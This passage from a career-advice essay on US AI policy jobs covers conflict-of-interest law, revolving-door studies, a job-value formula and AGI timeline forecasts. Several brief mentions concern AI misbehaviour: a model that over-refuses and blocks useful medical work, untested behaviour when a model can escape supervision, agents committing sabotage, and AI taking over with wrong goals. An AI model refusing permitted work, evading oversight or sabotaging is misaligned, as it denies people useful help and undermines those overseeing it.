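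The Vietnam War offers some support for this. After the Tet Offensive of early 1968, the new defense secretary, Clark Clifford, turned against further escalation. Pentagon officials who had doubted the war but stayed in their jobs, including Paul Warnke and Townsend Hoopes, helped change his mind. Johnson then stopped bombing most of North Vietnam. But the war went on for years, and by staying, those officials had helped to wage it.

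Officials have the strongest case for staying in a post that limits harm and would be hard to refill, and the weakest when their main job is to produce the policy they oppose. The crisis argument is a weak reason to stay on its own, because it could justify waiting through almost anything.

### Three harms that policy work can cause

80,000 Hours names three ways well-meaning officials might make things worse. One is to tie AI safety to a political camp, which makes it easier for opponents to dismiss. This may be why Collin Burns lost the post of director at the testing center, reportedly over his ties to Anthropic. Appointees are especially likely to do this harm because they need party ties to get their jobs. Outsiders can do it too, for example by funding attack ads against one party's candidates. Dean Ball and Ben Buchanan did the opposite with their joint article.

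Officials can also signal that risks are under control when they aren't. A developer whose model has been through the government's new hacking tests might tell customers that the government has examined it, and few would ask whether anyone had tested how the model behaves when it can escape supervision. Evaluators could prevent some of this by stating what they didn't test, but the testing center had reportedly stopped publishing its research by November. Private auditors can create the same false confidence, especially if the company they audit pays them and limits their access. False assurance from a government probably does more damage because people expect a government to be impartial.

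The third harm is blocking technology that would have done a lot of good. In February 2020, the Food and Drug Administration required American laboratories to get emergency authorization before using their own coronavirus tests, while many of the government's test kits were faulty. The requirement was meant to keep bad tests off the market, but it left the country with very few tests as the virus spread. A strict rule against AI models that answer sensitive biology questions could likewise slow vaccine research. Outsiders can cause this harm by persuading lawmakers to pass a badly drafted rule, and an AI company can cause it alone by making its model refuse too much.

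Avoiding one of these harms can make another more likely. A lenient safety test may falsely reassure people, while a very strict one may keep a useful model from doctors. The official who sets the threshold has to accept some risk of both.

### Whether government mistakes last longer

80,000 Hours claims that government mistakes are harder to reverse than outsiders' mistakes. This is most convincing for laws, because the advantage that defenders of the status quo have in Washington also protects bad laws once they pass. Expiry dates help only a little. For example, Congress gave several of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers an end date, then made most of them permanent in 2006.

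Executive action is easier to undo, as Trump showed with Biden's AI order. But a decision's effects can remain after it is reversed. The Food and Drug Administration relaxed its COVID-19 testing rule on 29 February 2020, the same month the rule took effect, but couldn't recover the weeks already lost.

Some outsiders' mistakes are permanent too. A company can't recall a dangerous open-weight model, and a researcher can't withdraw a published method for making one more dangerous. If a legislature enacts a think tank's mistaken proposal, the mistake becomes as hard to correct as one in any other law. Government work is still riskier on average, because an official's mistake can bind a whole industry without anyone else having to adopt it.

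80,000 Hours advises people to rule out actions that might do great damage, learn from experienced colleagues and choose projects that suit their abilities. It has recommended few Defense Department jobs, partly because the jobs could do harm. An engineer new to government could follow this advice by improving one test before trying to design a national licensing system.

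## Moving between government, nonprofits and AI companies

Many people who work on AI risk spend part of their careers in government and part outside it, so they often have to decide which to do first. Each job affects which later jobs are open to them and what they may do in those jobs. An engineer who earns shares in an AI company and then joins a federal agency will probably have to sell them. If she takes the government job first, she has no shares to sell, but she may face limits on contacting her old agency after she leaves.

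### Recent moves out of government

Dean Ball worked for the White House, a think tank and an AI company within fifteen months. He joined the Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April 2025 and announced on 11 August that he was returning to the Foundation for American Innovation, where he had briefly been a fellow, according to MeriTalk. On 6 July 2026 he joined OpenAI to lead a new team called Strategic Futures. The team works on the company's internal rules and legislative proposals, covering subjects such as catastrophic risk and AI systems that improve themselves.

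Ball explained the move in *That Untravell'd World*, on Hyperdimensional. He thinks AI companies will shape, and sometimes make, some of the most important decisions about governing AI, and he felt he couldn't develop his ideas further without seeing a company from the inside. He adds that this is specific to his career and that others can do good AI policy work outside AI companies.

Under Dean Ball's unusual agreement with OpenAI, nobody at the company may approve or edit his newsletter, his posts on X or his forthcoming book. He says he would have refused the job otherwise. He can't discuss confidential plans, and there may be legal limits on what he can say about lawsuits involving OpenAI. His new boss, Jason Kwon, said in Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) that they wouldn't always agree, which he considered a good thing. On paper, Ball can criticize his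 employer more freely than he could at OSTP, but it is too early to say whether OpenAI would keep its promise in a serious public disagreement.

Other officials have gone to AI companies. Thomas Lind left the National Cyber Director's office in June 2026 and joined OpenAI in October. CNBC reported in October that Sihao Huang had moved from OSTP to Anthropic. Dan Driscoll resigned as Army Secretary in September, after 18 months in the job and a long conflict with Defense Secretary Hegseth. OpenAI later hired him to advise on national security, according to Vipers, in *OpenAI hires former army secretary Dan Driscoll to cybersecurity role*.

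### From METR to a California agency

At the nonprofit METR, Michael Chen advised AI developers on how to assess and disclose catastrophic risks, and he helped review one developer's report on whether its AI agents might commit sabotage. In June 2026 he became AI science adviser to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

Chen's formal employer is the California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), a nonpartisan nonprofit that the state legislature voted to establish in 1988. CCST recruits experts for its AI Science Residency Program and places them in state agencies under a memorandum of understanding. According to CCST (2026), this arrangement keeps their scientific advice independent while letting them work within the agency's leadership team. Chen reports to the commander of the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. The program's other AI adviser, Justin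 Norman, used to be a technical director for AI at the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and now advises the California Department of Technology on definitions and thresholds in the state's AI safety laws.

Chen's post is more useful than its title suggests because he expects to help review the confidential risk summaries that SB 53 requires from large developers. He may therefore read material that his former colleagues at METR could see only with a developer's consent. He will also help plan the state's response to serious AI incidents. He can't order a developer to change anything, so his influence depends on whether his superiors take his advice.

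A post like this could suit someone whom federal agencies are unlikely to hire. The federal hiring restrictions don't apply to it, and the White House can't veto a candidate because of a past employer. A foreign researcher with a work permit may also have a better chance with a nonprofit employer, though applicants should check. CCST's announcement doesn't mention pay, the length of the residency or conflict-of-interest rules, so applicants should ask about those too.

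There are very few such posts, and the program began with only two in AI. State officials have no say over chip exports and seldom see classified evidence. Congress could override SB 53, and California gets a new governor in January 2027 who may care less about AI safety. Experience carrying out a state AI law might also hurt someone's chances of later getting a job in an administration that opposes such laws.

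### Taking a federal job with AI company shares

Suppose a researcher leaves a privately held AI company with $2 million in shares that cost her $200,000. The federal testing center offers her a $180,000-a-year job evaluating models.

She will probably have to disclose her holdings. Senior officials and most political appointees file public reports, while many career employees in sensitive jobs file confidential ones. New employees usually have to file within 30 days of starting. She should still talk to the agency's ethics office before accepting the job, since the shares may determine which work she can do.

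The main conflict-of-interest rule is a criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. It bars federal employees from working personally and substantially on a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their finances, or those of a spouse or minor child. If an employee still holds shares in the AI company she used to work for, a test of that company's model could easily be such a matter. A test of a competitor's model or a rule aimed at AI developers as a group might be one too, but a broad study of AI and the economy probably wouldn't be. An exemption covers holdings of up to $15,000 in a company that is a party to the matter, but only if the shares are publicly traded.

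If she keeps her shares, she has to stay out of all these matters, which is called recusal, and an evaluator would then have very little left to do. An accountant at the center could probably keep the same shares, because nothing in her work would affect their value.

The researcher will therefore probably have to sell her shares, which can take months. A private company often has to approve the buyer, and some let employees sell only at set times. If the Office of Government Ethics grants her a certificate of divestiture before she sells, she can postpone capital gains tax by moving the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. Her gain is $1.8 million, so at the top federal rate of 23.8% she could postpone up to $428,400 in tax. The certificate doesn't compensate her for unvested shares she gave up by leaving the company, or for any later rise in the share price.

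Even if she sells her shares, she normally can't work on matters involving the company as a party for a year after leaving it, unless the agency authorizes it. The center has testing agreements with five American developers. If her old employer is one of them, she could start with the other four. The restriction lasts two years if the company gave her a special payment of more than $10,000 because it knew she might join the government. Letting her keep shares she would otherwise have lost could count as such a payment.

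An agency can also grant a written waiver if it decides that an employee's financial interest is too small to affect the integrity of her work. The researcher's shares are worth eleven times her new salary, so a waiver would be hard to justify. In 2025 the White House granted David Sacks two waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI, but a new evaluator shouldn't count on similar treatment. That November, The New York Times reported that Sacks still had stakes in more than 400 companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules.

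These rules cover money and recent employment but not looser ties. For example, the Washington Examiner criticized Jason Matheny for his ties to nonprofits, which aren't necessarily a financial interest under section 208. An official can therefore obey the law and still be accused of a conflict of interest.

The cost of selling shares is a reason to work in government before joining an AI company. But the testing center needs people who understand how companies build advanced models, and people learn that mostly by working at those companies. An engineer who wants to do both could ask about share sales when negotiating the company job, years before applying to an agency.

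### Leaving government for a company

If a company approaches the researcher about a job while she is at the center, she has to decline or stop working on matters that affect the company. An evaluator might therefore have to hand a half-finished test to a colleague. Officials who file public financial reports must also notify their ethics office within three business days of starting negotiations.

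After she leaves, section 207 of the same title limits whom she may contact on her new employer's behalf:

| Former official | Restriction | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee | May not represent others before the government on a matter between specific parties that she worked on | Permanent |
| Any employee | May not do so on such a matter if it was pending under her responsibility in her last year | Two years |
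| Senior official | May not ask her former agency for official action on someone else's behalf | One year |
| Cabinet secretary or similar | May not ask her former department, or top political officials elsewhere in the executive branch, for such action | Two years |

Matters between specific parties include contracts, investigations and agreements. If the researcher negotiated the center's testing agreement with OpenAI, she could never represent OpenAI in a dispute with the government over that agreement. A general rule on chip exports usually doesn't count as such a matter, so the official who drafted it could lobby about it immediately after leaving, unless the one- or two-year ban on contacting former colleagues applied.

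These restrictions don't stop former officials from joining a company or, in most cases, from telling their new colleagues whom to call and what to say. President Biden's ethics pledge barred his senior appointees from some of this behind-the-scenes help for a year, but Trump revoked the pledge on his first day back in office.

Whether the one-year ban applies depends mostly on salary. If Ball earned enough at OSTP to count as a senior official, his ban had about five weeks left when he started at OpenAI.

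Companies can also restrict what employees say after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it. Someone who may later work for an independent evaluator should have a lawyer read any such agreement before they sign it.

### Past employers and party labels

People can lose a job because of where they used to work, even if they have followed every rule. Collin Burns reportedly lost the testing center's directorship over his ties to Anthropic.

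Anthropic's problems with the Trump administration are partly partisan. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that Anthropic annoyed the administration's AI officials by hiring several former Biden staffers in 2025. By June, after months of searching, it was close to hiring a Republican for its top government relations job. In February 2026 it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* notes that the company also employs lobbying firms with ties to each party.

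The hostility continued in mid-2026, when anonymous senior officials in a dispute over export controls described Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as arrogant and unavailable when the White House called. The company said he had been on the phone within 75 minutes, according to Fortune (2026). Hiring a few Republicans evidently wasn't enough to make up for a policy disagreement. Someone who joins Anthropic should expect its reputation to affect later applications.

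A partisan background that rules someone out in Washington may be useful in state capitals such as Albany or Atlanta. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that Jessica Schumer, a former Obama administration official whose father leads the Senate's Democrats, will oversee OpenAI's policy work across the Northeast. The Southeast job went to Caulder Harvill-Childs, who had worked for the Republican speaker of Georgia's House.

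An administration's goodwill toward people who served in it may not last. When Ball left OSTP, its director, Michael Kratsios, said the administration was fortunate to have him helping from outside. In July 2026, less than a year later, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot".

The quarrel was about Chinese AI models. Ball had predicted that the administration would eventually make it legally risky for American companies to use them, and had called this its "best strategy". He noted that the Pentagon and other agencies had already barred their own staff from using Chinese AI, which was a signal to regulated companies. Michael replied that the agencies had done this through a "democratic process". Sacks, by then an outside adviser, asked whether Ball wanted regulation that would benefit OpenAI. Ball answered that he wasn't endorsing poorly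 justified pressure against Chinese models, according to Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball*.

Ball's new job made Sacks's accusation much easier to believe, because a prediction that would have looked like analysis from a think-tank scholar looked like lobbying from an OpenAI executive. One official and one outside adviser don't speak for the whole administration, though Axios thought the dispute could bring OpenAI more scrutiny. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that opposes corporate influence on government, also criticized Ball in August in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

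### Whether officials favor future employers

The best argument for moving between sectors is that people bring their knowledge with them. Chen can judge a developer's risk report better because he worked on one at METR. Tarun Chhabra, who had pushed for the 2022 chip controls as a National Security Council official, later joined Anthropic and defended strict controls before a Senate committee. He knew how the government had made its decisions, and the senators could question him about them. Chhabra (2025) criticized the Biden administration, in which he had served, for acting too slowly.

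Chhabra's testimony also illustrates the concern about such moves. Anthropic benefits when its Chinese competitors can't buy advanced chips. Chhabra supported chip controls before he worked there, so he didn't adopt that view because of the job. But officials still in government may notice which opinions lead to well-paid jobs.

Companies also hire people who know the agencies they sell to. Joel Meyer, who helped set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force, now leads Anthropic's work with federal civilian agencies, according to the Revolving Door Project. Tino Cuéllar co-led the California expert group whose recommendations shaped SB 53, and later joined Anthropic, which the law regulates. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced the group's report, and Anthropic supported the bill.

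Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists more than 100 senior officials who have joined the AI industry, which it defines to include investment firms that back AI startups and consultants with AI clients. The count can't show how common these moves are without the total number of senior officials who left, and it can't show whether anyone made different decisions in the hope of a job. The group acknowledges that the Trump administration may have pushed out some officials who had planned to stay. Financial News (2026) reports that academics and policy experts worry about how the industry's hiring will affect future regulation.

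Researchers have tested for favoritism in other fields. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), studied US patent examiners who later joined law firms that file patent applications. They compared each examiner's decisions on the future employer's applications with the same examiner's decisions on other firms' applications, and with other examiners' decisions on that employer's applications. Examiners granted over 10% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient toward other firms that might have hired them. Other inventors cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests lower quality.

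A study of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, mostly found the opposite. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan and three colleagues followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC sued the chief executive. On average, lawyers who later joined private firms got tougher results. The study also found some signs of leniency, for example among lawyers based in Washington.

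The difference may come from how each group impresses employers. An SEC lawyer builds a reputation by winning hard cases in public, while an examiner who rejects a weak application may only annoy the firm that filed it. AI evaluators could resemble either group, depending on whether the testing center publishes its findings. An evaluator can build a reputation by discovering a dangerous flaw if the findings are public, but if they stay secret, the developer may be the only potential employer that knows how strict she was. The center has reportedly stopped publishing, which makes favoritism a more serious concern.

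*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that when a senator left office, the revenue generated by lobbyists who had once worked on that senator's staff fell by 24%. Their knowledge of policy hadn't changed, so the drop mainly reflects the value of access to that senator. The remaining revenue could come from expertise, other contacts or both. An official hired by an AI company mainly for her White House contacts may therefore lose much of her value to the company at the next election, while an evaluator who knows how to test a model should keep most of hers.

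## Weighing the options: a worked comparison

A White House post may offer more influence than a think-tank job, but it is harder to get and usually shorter. A simple formula helps to keep these considerations apart:

V = p × T × w × s × d − h

V is the expected value of pursuing a post. The other letters mean:

- p: the chance of getting the post
- T: the years the person would spend in it
- w: the decisions relevant to catastrophic AI risk that reach the post each year
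- s: the share of each decision's outcome that someone in the post can shift
- d: the part of that shift that the next-best candidate would not have made
- h: the harm the person can expect to do.

V is measured in important decisions, so a V of 1 would mean that the person could expect to change the whole outcome of one, such as whether China may buy a certain chip. Real values are far smaller. The formula is a thinking aid rather than an established method, and the numbers below are invented.

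### An adviser post and a think-tank job

Suppose someone could aim for a job as a senior White House adviser or for a research job at a think tank.

| | Adviser | Think tank |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting the post (p) | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Years in it (T) | 0.5 | 3 |
| Relevant decisions per year (w) | 2 | 2 |
| Share of each outcome (s) | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Part the runner-up would not have done (d) | 0.5 | 0.7 |
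| Value before applying | 0.0005 | 0.0025 |
| Value with an offer in hand (p = 1) | 0.025 | 0.0084 |

Dean Ball stayed at OSTP for slightly less than half a year. According to Wildeford, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, advertised three-year appointments in 2025.

Before the person applies anywhere, the think-tank job is worth five times as much as the adviser post, but once both employers have made an offer, the adviser post is worth about three times as much as the think-tank job. The only difference between the two calculations is the chance of getting each job.

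It can therefore be a mistake to plan a career around a post that would be worth accepting. Most people who spend years building contacts and party credentials for a White House job will never get one. In this example, the adviser post is the better goal only if the chance of getting it is above about 10%. A campaign aide whose old boss is doing the hiring might have that chance. Anyone else can still apply while working at the think tank, since applying takes little effort.

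Both calculations set h to zero. The adviser post would lose its lead over the think tank if its expected harm were 0.0166 higher than the think tank's, which equals a one-in-60 chance of completely ruining one decision. An adviser with five minutes for each request could hardly rule out a risk that small. But a think-tank researcher can do harm too, so only the difference between the two jobs counts. For someone without an offer, h also has to shrink along with p, because a rejected applicant can't do harm in the post.

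### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out career capital. Suppose three years at the think tank would raise the person's chance of later becoming an adviser from 2% to 10%. Those eight percentage points are worth 0.08 × 0.025, or 0.002, which adds almost a quarter to the value of the think-tank job. The adviser post also builds career capital. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, White House alumni often move into senior agency jobs or return later at a higher level.

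It also handles shared effort badly. For example, a researcher might draft a rule on AI audits, an adviser might persuade an agency to take it up, and a career official might turn it into something enforceable. If the rule needed all three people, each can truthfully claim its whole effect, and the claims add up to 300%. This matters little to one person choosing a job, but it could lead a funder to pay for three advisers and no one to write the drafts they need.

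The largest uncertainty is s, which nobody has measured for either job. Ball and Ben Buchanan apparently had a lot of influence, but people interviewed them because of it, so they are a poor guide to the average adviser. Suppose nine advisers in ten can shift only 0.5% of each decision, while the tenth happens to be there when the president wants a plan and can shift 45.5%. The average is still 5%, as in the table, but nine times out of ten the adviser post would be worth 0.0025, less than a third of the think-tank job's value.

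Someone who cares only about the average should still take the adviser post. But the average depends heavily on how often the lucky case occurs. If it happens to one adviser in 50 instead of one in ten, the post is worth 0.007 on average, and the think-tank job is better even for someone who already has both offers. Former advisers who achieved little could help an applicant estimate the odds, though they are harder to find than the ones who give interviews.

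The formula also treats all decisions as equally important and ignores the time that newcomers need to learn a job.

### Personal fit

Personal fit affects several terms. Someone who suits a job is more likely to get it, stays longer, persuades more people and is harder to replace. Because the formula multiplies these terms, small differences compound. A person who is 20% better than average on p, T, s and d would produce about twice the average value (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), while a person who is 20% worse on all four would produce about 40% of it.

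*The US AI policy landscape* describes who suits each type of workplace. White House and congressional jobs suit people who like a fast, social and political environment and can cover many issues at once. Think tanks suit people who can spend a long time on one research project and explain it simply. Agency jobs suit people with technical expertise and patience with bureaucracy, and advocacy suits people who are good at building coalitions.

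80,000 Hours adds that networking and status matter in Washington as well as merit, and that people who find this draining might do better in research. It also warns that officials often can't tell whether a policy they helped to enact did any good. A researcher used to seeing an experiment succeed or fail within a week may find this uncertainty harder than the long hours.

These descriptions generalize about institutions with thousands of employees. Someone would learn more about their own fit from an internship or a one-year fellowship, and a badly matched job is much easier to leave after a year than after moving across the country and earning a law degree.

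### Forecasts of when the main decisions will come

The value of any job depends on whether the person is in it when the important decisions come up. Forecasters use the arrival of very capable AI as a rough deadline for those decisions, but their estimates of when it will arrive differ by decades. Many of the forecasts are for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

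The AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*, expects the change soon. It forecasts when AI will reach the level of an "automated coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. In its next update, the group estimated that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% of that speed, in early 2028. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, is more cautious and gives it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030.

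The group also extrapolated from trends in the length of tasks AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue, and got similar dates from all three. This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgment and admit that their existing views may have influenced those choices. The forecasts also assume that nobody slows AI down, though many people who go into AI policy hope to do so.

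People at the AI companies give similar dates. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. By October 2026 his estimate was two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Jack Clark of Anthropic sees a 60% chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2028 (Qureshi, 2026). In November, Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) cited experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

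Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert puts AGI at 2050 if it arrives this century, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with strong records at predicting world events, put it at 2047. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because the institute sets a demanding standard for AGI. An automated coder could exist years before AI can do every desk job better than most professionals.

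Recent evidence favors the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a cofounder of 80,000 Hours, compared predictions with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Still, forecasters who misjudged those 18 months could be right that the last few abilities will take decades.

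Forecasts also change a lot. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) found that almost everyone who revised a forecast during 2025 moved it later, while everyone who did so between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Someone who starts a three-year degree based on a forecast could easily see that forecast change before they graduate.

### When it still pays to prepare

Suppose all the main decisions come by the end of 2028. The last year of a three-year think-tank job that starts in January 2027 would then come too late to affect them, so the job's value with an offer in hand falls from 0.0084 to 0.0056. A half-year adviser post in 2027 keeps its full value. If the decisions come in the 2030s instead, the adviser post ends before any of them, while the think-tank researcher has time to build a reputation and find a better post.

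Todd described the dilemma in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. If AGI comes very soon, the world would be least prepared and each extra person would matter most, which is one argument for acting as if it will. But a first-year student can do little before 2029, whereas someone who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 to 100 times as much. He concludes that most people should plan for a date somewhat later than the shortest forecasts. Younger people should lean toward later dates because they gain most from preparing, while established people can concentrate on the next few years. The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* reframes his advice as a question about when a person's own impact will peak rather than when AGI will arrive.

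A little arithmetic shows how much preparation has to achieve. Let F be the chance that the main decisions come before someone finishes preparing, and let k be the number of times preparation multiplies their impact. Early decisions may also matter more than late ones, by a factor m. Someone who starts work immediately can expect mF + (1 − F). Someone who prepares first misses the early decisions and can expect k(1 − F). Preparing is therefore better when

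k > 1 + mF / (1 − F).

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, provides some values of F in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He divided one of Kokotajlo's forecasts by presidential term, which gave a 28% chance that AI matches top human experts at nearly everything during the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after, and 24% later. Ord's own forecast is for AI that doubles the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. He gives a one-in-five chance that such AI arrives within five years, and his median is 2038.

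| Forecast | Preparation ends | Chance that AI arrives first | Gain needed if early decisions matter equally | Gain needed if they matter three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2029 | 28% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| Kokotajlo | January 2033 | 63% | 2.7 times | 6.1 times |
| Ord | About 2031 | 20% | 1.25 times | 1.75 times |
| Median expert, if AGI arrives this century | 2039 | 25% | 1.3 times | 2 times |

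Even on Kokotajlo's forecast, two years of preparation are worthwhile if they roughly double a person's impact. That seems achievable for a beginner who gets a good job in Congress, but much less so for someone who already knows the field. Six years of preparation would have to increase impact far more. The required gains are probably larger still, because many of the important decisions will have to be made before the AI arrives. Someone who is 90% sure that all of those decisions will be made by 2028 would need a tenfold gain from any preparation that continues past then.

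80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. Its November 2025 guide says some career capital is often still worth building unless a person is highly confident that AGI is fairly likely by 2027 or earlier. That date was then about two years away, so the equivalent in late 2026 would be roughly the end of 2028. Several of the forecasts above are close to that date, although few of the forecasters are highly confident. The guide also says people tend to overestimate how long it takes to become useful in AI policy, and generally advises against starting a PhD for a policy career because it can take more than six years.

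Ord defends slower plans more strongly. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first. One of his examples is climbing the ranks of a government. But he points out that the world may be very different by 2035, with different companies in the lead and perhaps a China that makes its own advanced chips. Someone preparing for the 2030s should therefore learn how agencies write rules and how laws pass, and focus less on who currently runs each White House office.

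### The change of administration in January 2029

A new president takes office on 20 January 2029 whichever party wins, because the Constitution bars Trump from being elected a third time. A political appointee who starts in early 2027 therefore has at most about two years.

Someone who expects the main decisions by 2028 has to influence the people now in power. Anyone with Republican ties could try for a political appointment immediately. Anyone else has almost no chance of getting most of those posts and would make better use of the time in a technical job at an agency, an AI company or a state government.

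Someone who expects them in the 2030s can treat early 2029 as the main chance to get in. The next president will make thousands of appointments, many in the first months, so p will be far higher then than in an ordinary year. But p also depends on the election. Suppose each party is equally likely to win. A Democrat with a 10% chance of a post if her party wins, and none if it loses, then has a 5% chance overall. If her party loses, she has to wait at least four more years.

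The hardest case falls between these two. An interview by Rodriguez and Cox for 80,000 Hours discusses a plan to slow AI development through a deal with China, in which the president would face the key decision in 2028 or 2029. An adviser to the current president could spend a year preparing for that decision and leave weeks before it, while a career official could stay and brief both presidents. Career posts are therefore unusually attractive to anyone who expects the crucial moment to fall near the handover, provided they can get one in time and the new administration keeps them.

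### Three people deciding

A machine learning researcher at an AI company has an offer from the federal testing center. She doesn't need to estimate p, and d is probably high, because the center struggles to recruit people with her skills. She needs little preparation, so short timelines are a reason to go now. Unless she finds bureaucracy unbearable, she should accept and plan to stay for about two years.

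Her answer would change if nobody who can delay or alter a model's release reads the center's reports, because s would then be close to zero and no amount of technical skill would make up for it. She could ask the center's current and former staff for an example of a test that led a company or an official to change something. If they can't give her one, an independent evaluator or her own company's safety team is probably the better choice.

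The second person has just finished a law degree and is looking for a first job. He has offers from a congressional office and a think tank, and he could also apply to be a junior lawyer at an agency. He should probably take the job in Congress. According to *The US AI policy landscape*, a good staffer can rise from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, so he could reach one around the time the next administration is hiring. The agency job is the weakest option, because it could take him much longer to reach a senior post. In Congress, he would have to commit to a party, accept low pay and often work more than 60 hours a week during sessions. If he would hate that, the think tank is better, since he probably wouldn't stay in Congress long enough to be promoted.

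Good evidence that the main decisions will come before 2029 would change his answer. He would then have little time to use his contacts, so he should look for a job that lets him work on AI immediately, such as drafting a state AI bill for an advocacy group this year, even if it does less for his later career.

The third is a civil servant who has worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department for eight years. She already knows the job and might be hard to replace. 80,000 Hours thinks the civil service can be a good path for people who are already fairly senior. She also has less to gain from further preparation than the law graduate, so on Todd's reasoning she should concentrate on the next few years. She should stay and try to help brief the next administration's appointees in 2029.

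That advice depends on w. If her office won't handle any important AI decisions before or soon after the handover, her experience and job security are of very little use there. She could count the decisions it made in the past year that affected how companies build, test or sell advanced AI. If there were none, she should ask for a temporary assignment to an office that makes such decisions. She would remain a Commerce Department employee and could return to her old job if the assignment went badly.
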